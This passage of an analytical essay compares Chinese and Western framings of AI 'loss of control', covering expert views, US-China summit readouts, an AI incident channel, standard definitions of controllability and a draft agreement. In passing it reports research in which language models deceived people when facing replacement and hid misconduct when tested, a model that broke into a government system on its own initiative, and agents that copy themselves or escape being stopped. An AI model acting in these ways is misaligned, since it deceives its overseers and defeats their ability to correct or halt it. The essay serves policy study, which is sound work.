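Zeng Yi, who had warned the Security Council about extinction in 2023, made the technical case to a Chinese audience in a dialogue with the People's Daily commentator Peng Fei. Peng objected that people have feared earlier technologies and learned to manage them. Zeng replied that superintelligence would not be a tool like the others, because it might think independently and surpass human intelligence. He said the central risk was "failed alignment and loss of control" (对齐失败和失控), and that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic as its abilities grew.

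Zeng cited research in which language models deceived people when facing replacement and hid misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. Findings like these also worry Western researchers, and Zeng's argument doesn't depend on trusting an American company's motives.

Some Chinese researchers share the concern about loss of control and have raised it jointly with Western researchers. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, who wrote a column on the July 2026 break-in, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems.

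Chinese readers who accept the danger don't always accept Western comparisons. Su and Jia argue that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons emphasises that both are disruptive technologies but overlooks how differently they work. They also criticise it for relying on a Cold War model of two superpowers, which leaves out everyone else. Su and Jia still want global cooperation on AI safety, but they doubt that the nuclear regime is a good model for it. Their doubt challenges Bengio's call for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

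In a March 2026 interview, which China Daily excerpted because of growing concern about AI agents, the engineer Wu Hequan described large models as systems that generate the most probable output. He said they lack a real understanding of the physical world, hallucinate, and struggle with practical industrial tasks. On this view, an agent can be dangerous because it is unreliable, even if it has no ambitions of its own. This is consistent with the Huanqiu commentary from May, which attributed the danger of agents to their extensive permissions. Engineers can limit what an agent may access without first settling whether superintelligence is possible. But Wu's description fits the July attack on a software maintainer less well, since Mythos 5 carried out its task quite competently.

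These scientists have different degrees of access to people who make policy.

| Person | The danger, as they describe it | Connection to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems | Great prestige; Xi publicly answered a letter from Yao in 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Loss of control and misuse, alongside concentrated power | Chaired the expert committee behind the 2019 principles and 2021 norms |
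| Zeng Yi | Superintelligence with goals that don't match human values | Served on the same committee; heads a safety institute in Beijing |
| Wu Hequan | Unreliable models that carry out real tasks | Member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government |
| Gao Wen | Uncontrollable machine consciousness (2021) | Sits on the national AI advisory committee; lectured the Politburo in 2018 |

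Singer and Sheehan describe a growing number of senior academics with close government connections who have raised catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. But of the five, Gao perhaps has the most direct access to the leadership, and has argued in public against slowing down. Officials who warn about AI may also have other dangers in mind. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, the minister of state security published a list of six main risks from AI that included a threat to the security of the political regime.

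### Do the warnings serve American interests?

Some Western texts themselves link AI safety to beating China. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant "controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. "Controllable" here refers to Washington's control over China's chip supply. In a May 2026 paper on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Party to catch up. Amodei's January 2026 essay warned both that AI could seize power and that autocracies could use it for repression, and recommended chip controls along with safety research and transparency rules, as Semafor reported.

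Someone who sincerely fears runaway AI can have a reason to support chip controls. If the leading country slows down while a rival is close behind, the rival may overtake it and be less careful. A bigger lead would give the leader time to be cautious. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down too.

The argument is weak because it requires China to trust the leading country to use its lead to be cautious. American politicians gave it little reason to. Donald Trump said that he wanted to keep the lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. If Washington used the extra years to keep racing, the Huanqiu commentator would have been right about the result even if Amodei had been honest.

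Western safety advocates don't all share Amodei's position. MIRI, which has a bleaker view of the danger than Anthropic, collects Chinese statements because it wants an agreement with Beijing. Bengio calls for treaties. Others accept the race and argue that safety can fit within it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points to a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. The sharpest Western criticism is rather similar to Chinese criticism. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race has distorted policy in both countries and undermined cooperation. So the containment reading describes Anthropic's policy proposals fairly well and MIRI's badly.

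The view that these warnings are a pretext for holding back Chinese AI also describes the American government badly. Washington does want to hold back Chinese AI, but it has rarely needed warnings about loss of control to justify that. Its controls on advanced chips date from October 2022, and it defends them on national security grounds. A government looking for a pretext would presumably have welcomed the September warnings, but Trump attributed them to "very negative forces" that he said were exaggerating. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) lists "de-ethicisation" (去伦理化) and minimal regulation among the features of his AI policy.

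The commercial reading also has trouble explaining warnings from outside company leadership. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger, which is hard to see as marketing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which documented the July attack, sells no models, and its findings embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute itself.

Chinese officials also find such warnings useful. Zhang Hanhui, China's ambassador to Russia, told the TASS news agency that profit and the pursuit of dominance had let American AI "grow unchecked". Zhang cited chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and the bomber who used ChatGPT to plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Both examples involve harm to or by users rather than a system that nobody could stop.

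### Could the warnings be true anyway?

A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, but it can't show that the claim is false. Several of the Chinese critics accept this. Liu Shaoshan, after explaining how companies profit from fear, said that people should take the long-term risks seriously. In another article for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang find that China's tech and policy communities, much like Americans, have been sceptical of the calls to slow down but have not rejected them.

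Xiao Qian, for example, holds both views. Xiao told the Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. But in an essay for Tsinghua's security studies centre, *人工智能安全——中美关系不应忽视的合作议题* ("AI safety, an area of cooperation that China-US relations shouldn't neglect"), Xiao calls for wider expert talks on frontier risks, better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Xiao adds that Washington shouldn't treat every question of AI governance as part of technological containment.

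Chinese scientists could also check many of the warnings by repeating published experiments about deception and resistance to shutdown on their own strong open models. This would be a less drastic way to "feel the risks" than Xu's acceleration. But some of the most alarming results concern particular American models, and the June suspension cut off everyone's access to two of them. The commerce ministry complained on 9 September that, even in normal times, some American companies write broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements. There may be good security reasons for those restrictions, but they also leave a sceptical researcher in Beijing to rely on Anthropic's account of the results.

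## Which words about control have both sides accepted?

The clearest shared sentence about control is probably the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's published account of the meeting, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Chinese version, which the state broadcaster CCTV repeated in October 2026, they confirmed 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The Chinese can mean that humans control the decision to use the weapons, or that the two leaders uphold a decision that humans control the weapons' use. The difference matters little, because humans are in control in both readings.

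The sentence answers most of the four questions. Humans control one decision, and each country's existing chain of command determines which humans. The two leaders didn't name the failure they feared, but it is presumably a machine ordering a launch. The duty is to "maintain" what both countries were already doing, which helps explain why they could agree. Neither had to publish anything, stop selling anything or let in an inspector.

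The sentence doesn't cover what software tells the humans who decide. CCTV's programme also relayed a CNN report from September 2026 that American forces had prepared to stop and board a merchant ship because intelligence indicated that it carried nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer looked again and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Humans controlled the decision throughout, but one of them passed on the chatbot's error before another caught it. A president who reads a false warning written by a chatbot also keeps control over the decision to launch. In CCTV's translation, the CNN reporter says that such an episode could lead to 失控, which here means losing control of the crisis rather than of the machine.

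Biden and Xi also said that they would develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they did not say who would control it. Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin could have extended Biden and Xi's sentence on nuclear weapons to Russia when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises talks on nuclear risks, but none of its four points mentions AI.

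### Bletchley, Seoul and the United Nations

China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is probably the closest the Chinese government has come to signing a Western description of loss of control. The concern is that a highly capable AI model will depart from what people intended. But the signatories didn't specify whose intent counts, and a developer, a user and a government may want different things from the same model. The governments took on light duties, promising to work together to understand the risks. They also said that companies building the most capable models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing.

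In Seoul six months later, ministers were more specific. They named models that might evade human oversight, or copy and adapt themselves without explicit human approval. The United States and Britain signed the ministers' statement. China took part in the summit but didn't sign. Beijing probably didn't object to the idea itself, because four months later TC260 published its own warning about AI that copies itself and seeks power.

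Both governments have also accepted the UN formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which comes from an American resolution that China co-sponsored and the General Assembly adopted in March 2024. In the Chinese text the formula is 安全、可靠和值得信赖, which pairs "secure" with 可靠, a word that usually means "reliable". The official translators of Xi's July 2026 speech may have followed this pairing when they wrote "safe, secure and controllable". The Chinese formula, 安全、可靠、可控, begins with the same two adjectives as the UN's but ends with "controllable" instead of "trustworthy".

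### One agreement, two readouts

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would discuss AI. The two countries' negotiators then did so in September, during consultations on trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry described them as the two sides' first dialogue on AI, although officials had already discussed it once, in Geneva in May 2024.

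Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the leaders met, and that their talks ended without a formal agreement on AI. In the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urges safeguards while Trump resists curbs. Xi also said on 24 September that the two countries have the ability and the duty to develop AI well and to "manage and control" (管控) it well, according to Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper. The controllers in that sentence are the two governments, whereas in "under human control" they are simply humans.

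Each government published its account of the results on 26 September. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes it. The table's information on the Chinese account comes from ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Chinese press reports.

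| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents (人工智能相关事件) |

The two accounts match closely, apart from the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xi's officials evidently didn't feel bound to do so. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of the next summit, Xi talks about 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and Trump talks about 超级智能 (super intelligence), which he lists with farm products and energy as a field for cooperation. Xinhua's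 official English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits Trump's remark.

The American name "Super Intelligence" can mislead people in both languages. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses humans, and 超级智能 is a normal Chinese translation of it. Trump uses the name to mean AI. According to CCTV, he ordered the American government to adopt it on 29 September because "artificial" suggested to him that the technology was fake. The title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore covers chatbots too, but someone who knows only the title might think the two countries had set up talks on the danger MIRI warns about.

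The September agreement barely addresses the four questions. Neither readout names a controller or a failure, and the two governments' duty is to talk and keep a channel open. Both governments accepted the same wording partly because it isn't about control.

### What counts as an incident?

The channel would be more clearly connected to loss of control if the two governments decided which events to report. The fullest Chinese account of what that would involve is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss") by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It wants the two sides to settle which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as serious 失控 ("loss of control"). They would then have to agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what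 information to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. Yuyuan Tantian's examples are models that get out of control or escape.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they check advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. China's public summary mentioned the incident channel but neither of these subjects.

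A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already running, while Bessent spoke in November of a channel the two governments were still setting up.

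When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for emergencies in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they didn't define an emergency. The hotline could work without a definition because the leaders who used it could recognise a crisis. CCTV reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI has discussed something similar for AI. But an AI incident may first come to the attention of an engineer at a company, who needs a rule to know whether to call the government.

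The right rule depends on which failure the two governments fear. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that one side will mistake a technical accident for an attack. To prevent that, each government would report any agent of its own that strays into the other's networks, even if it does no harm. If the governments instead fear a system that nobody can stop, the rule should depend on whether copies of it are still running, wherever they are.

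An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September shows the difference. During an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. CCTV called the incident the first case of an AI breaking into a government system on its own initiative. Under LaRoche's concern, Washington would have had no obligation to call Beijing, because the system was Australian. Under the other concern, Beijing might want to hear about the incident as evidence of what such agents can do.

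Bessent's phrase "its models" is also unclear. If criminals in a third country download an open Chinese model and it attacks an American bank, it is hard to say whose incident that is. Chinese officials may also have another sense of losing control in mind at the talks. When two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, they cited the risk that AI technology could "escape control or spread improperly", in EconoTimes' paraphrase. Under an export rule, the state that grants the licence is the controller, so smuggled model weights might be a serious loss of control even if the model behaved perfectly.

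### Shenzhen

It isn't clear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a date, and its spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge (Beijing Daily). By 17 November the governments had still not announced one. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and IANS had guessed in September that this meeting was the "next exchange" the White House had in mind. But five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), a column in the business magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as due in November. Abiri thought reporting incidents was a good first step but helps only after something has gone wrong, and wanted the two governments to turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

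In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that it "always remains under human control", in Xinhua's English. EconoTimes has "security risks", because the Chinese word is again 安全. Xi didn't use 失控. Xinhua doesn't record a reply from Trump on human control in either language. Trump told the wider gathering the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents may not have been disagreeing about the same thing, because Trump was talking about regulators and Xi didn't say who should be in control.

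The next day Bessent described a much firmer agreement, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments confirm this, it would extend the 2024 sentence from nuclear weapons to war in general. So far it rests on one official's account, and Xinhua's readouts of the meeting don't mention military decisions.

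Bessent's version is also looser than the nuclear one. He first applied it to "any military decisions" and a moment later to a "major military operation", which would leave out a drone that picks its own target in a smaller operation. He also spoke of humans being "involved", a word that covers even the analyst who passed on the chatbot's mistake about the merchant ship.

### What the experts have written

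Chinese experts have been more precise about what a human has to do. A glossary that Tsinghua CISS published in August 2024, before the one with the entry on 失控, includes "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. The compilers noted that it was an academic idea and not an official military term. They took it to require considerably more than human involvement, with a person giving final confirmation at the key points of an attack, such as verifying the target, locking on to it and striking, so that nobody relies entirely on the weapon's own judgement.

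China's official position, which the glossary reproduces, is more permissive. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they had at least five features: they are lethal, they act without any human intervention throughout their mission, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, a manufacturer could avoid the category by fitting an off switch. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control and people can halt them at any time. American military policy avoids the phrase, and since 2012 has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

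The glossary treats "controllability" (可控性) as another name for "human control" (人类控制). Under its definition, human judgement is part of the development, deployment and use of an AI system, so that people can guide, supervise, assess, intervene in, suspend or terminate what it does, and humans bear final responsibility. If Chinese officials accepted this definition, "safe, reliable and controllable" and "always under human control" would mean nearly the same thing. But the 2025 glossary from the same centre also applies controllability to generated content, so even one team of specialists hasn't used the word in a single sense.

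A working group of 14 people, all from Chinese institutions and several with military backgrounds, wrote the 2024 glossary without American co-authors. Still, they seem to have worked from English terms. The glossary explains that Chinese officers speak of a "command relationship" where English has "chain of command", and that the nearest Chinese idea to a "decision point" is a commander making up his mind. Brookings, an American think tank, has run a Track II dialogue with the centre since 2019, in which experts and former officials talk without formally representing their governments. In *From Geneva*, a podcast drawing on seven years of such talks, Hass and Edelman (2026) discuss shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, both of which can involve people misusing a model that obeys them. Participants will also need to be careful with abbreviations, since "SI" stands for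 swarm intelligence in the Tsinghua glossary.

Scientists from both sides have gone further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings whose participants include Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed, in both English and Chinese, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for "alignment and human control" (对齐与人类控制) of advanced AI, and asked developers to show regulators that a system is safe before deploying it. The English and Chinese match much more closely than in the leaders' readouts, partly because 对齐 is a translation of the English technical term and the scientists used 人类控制 instead of the ambiguous 可控. Their statements answer all four questions fairly well, but don't commit any government or company.

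### The standard definition

Engineers already have a definition of controllability that both sides could use. The international standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989 of 2022, defines it as a property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in how the system works. China's national standard, GB/T 41867 of the same year, appears to define 可控性 (controllability) in nearly the same way. This definition would be a neutral starting point for negotiators because it doesn't involve censorship or Chinese ownership.

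The definition is neutral because it leaves out almost everything the two sides argue about. It doesn't specify who can intervene, so "another external agent" could be a monitoring program, a censor or a hacker. If an American company can remotely switch off its model in a Chinese bank, the model is controllable by this definition, but a Chinese official who wants 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") technology would reject it because of that remote switch. The definition also doesn't require the intervention to work. An agent that accepts a stop command after leaving a copy running elsewhere still allows some intervention, even though people have lost control of it.

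The Tsinghua compilers cite the national standard in their entries on explainability, reliability and predictability, but for controllability they cite two foreign ministry position papers and a guide to AI ethics. They may have found the standard's treatment of controllability too thin.

### One sentence for Beijing and London

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed that governments agree on human control as a principle, and he wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office published the call on 30 November 2026 under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The wording is very close to Xi's in July, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI is always under human control"), which CCTV News released as a short video the same day.

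| | Xi, July 2026 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | Humans (人类) | Humans |
| What is controlled? | AI | AI |
| Which failure is feared? | Abuse, and risks from the technology and its wide use | AI that improves itself without human direction |
| What duty follows? | Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |

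The Chinese and British governments could both sign the statement "humans must always remain in control of AI" without changing anything they do. Each could truthfully say it was already keeping the promise. Chinese officials could point to the chatbot rules and their emergency response systems, and British officials could point to the AI Security Institute's tests of whether models resist oversight.

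They would find it harder to agree on the duties. Independent checks might mean that outsiders test Chinese models and publish the results, including answers that censors would want to suppress. Disclosure is probably easier, since China already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States, also a G20 member, may be a bigger obstacle than China, given what Trump said in Shenzhen about global regulation.

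A sentence that means the same in both languages would have to avoid "controllable", "loss of control" and even "human control". One possible draft:

> Any organisation that runs an AI agent, including a government body, must be able to stop the agent and every copy of it. The organisation must test this before using the agent and, if it cannot stop the agent, tell its own government within 24 hours.

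> 运行人工智能智能体的任何组织，包括政府部门，都必须能够停止该智能体及其所有副本。该组织须在投入使用前对此进行测试；如果无法停止，须在24小时内报告本国政府。

Here the organisation that runs an agent is responsible for controlling the agent and its copies. Control fails when the agent won't stop, and the organisation's duties are to test and to report. Censors' keyword filters and trade officials' purchases of Chinese chips can't satisfy these duties. The reports would also give the two governments a working definition of an incident, as any case in which an agent wasn't stopped within the day, and each could pass such cases on to the other.

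The draft does not address criminals whose agents obey them, or people who gradually hand their decisions to software they could still switch off. It places no duty on a company that publishes an open model unless the company also runs the model as an agent. Finding "every copy" may be impossible once an agent has escaped. The words "including a government body" would cover cases like the British institute's in July 2026, but they would also cover armies, and Washington and Beijing would probably both want to remove that phrase.
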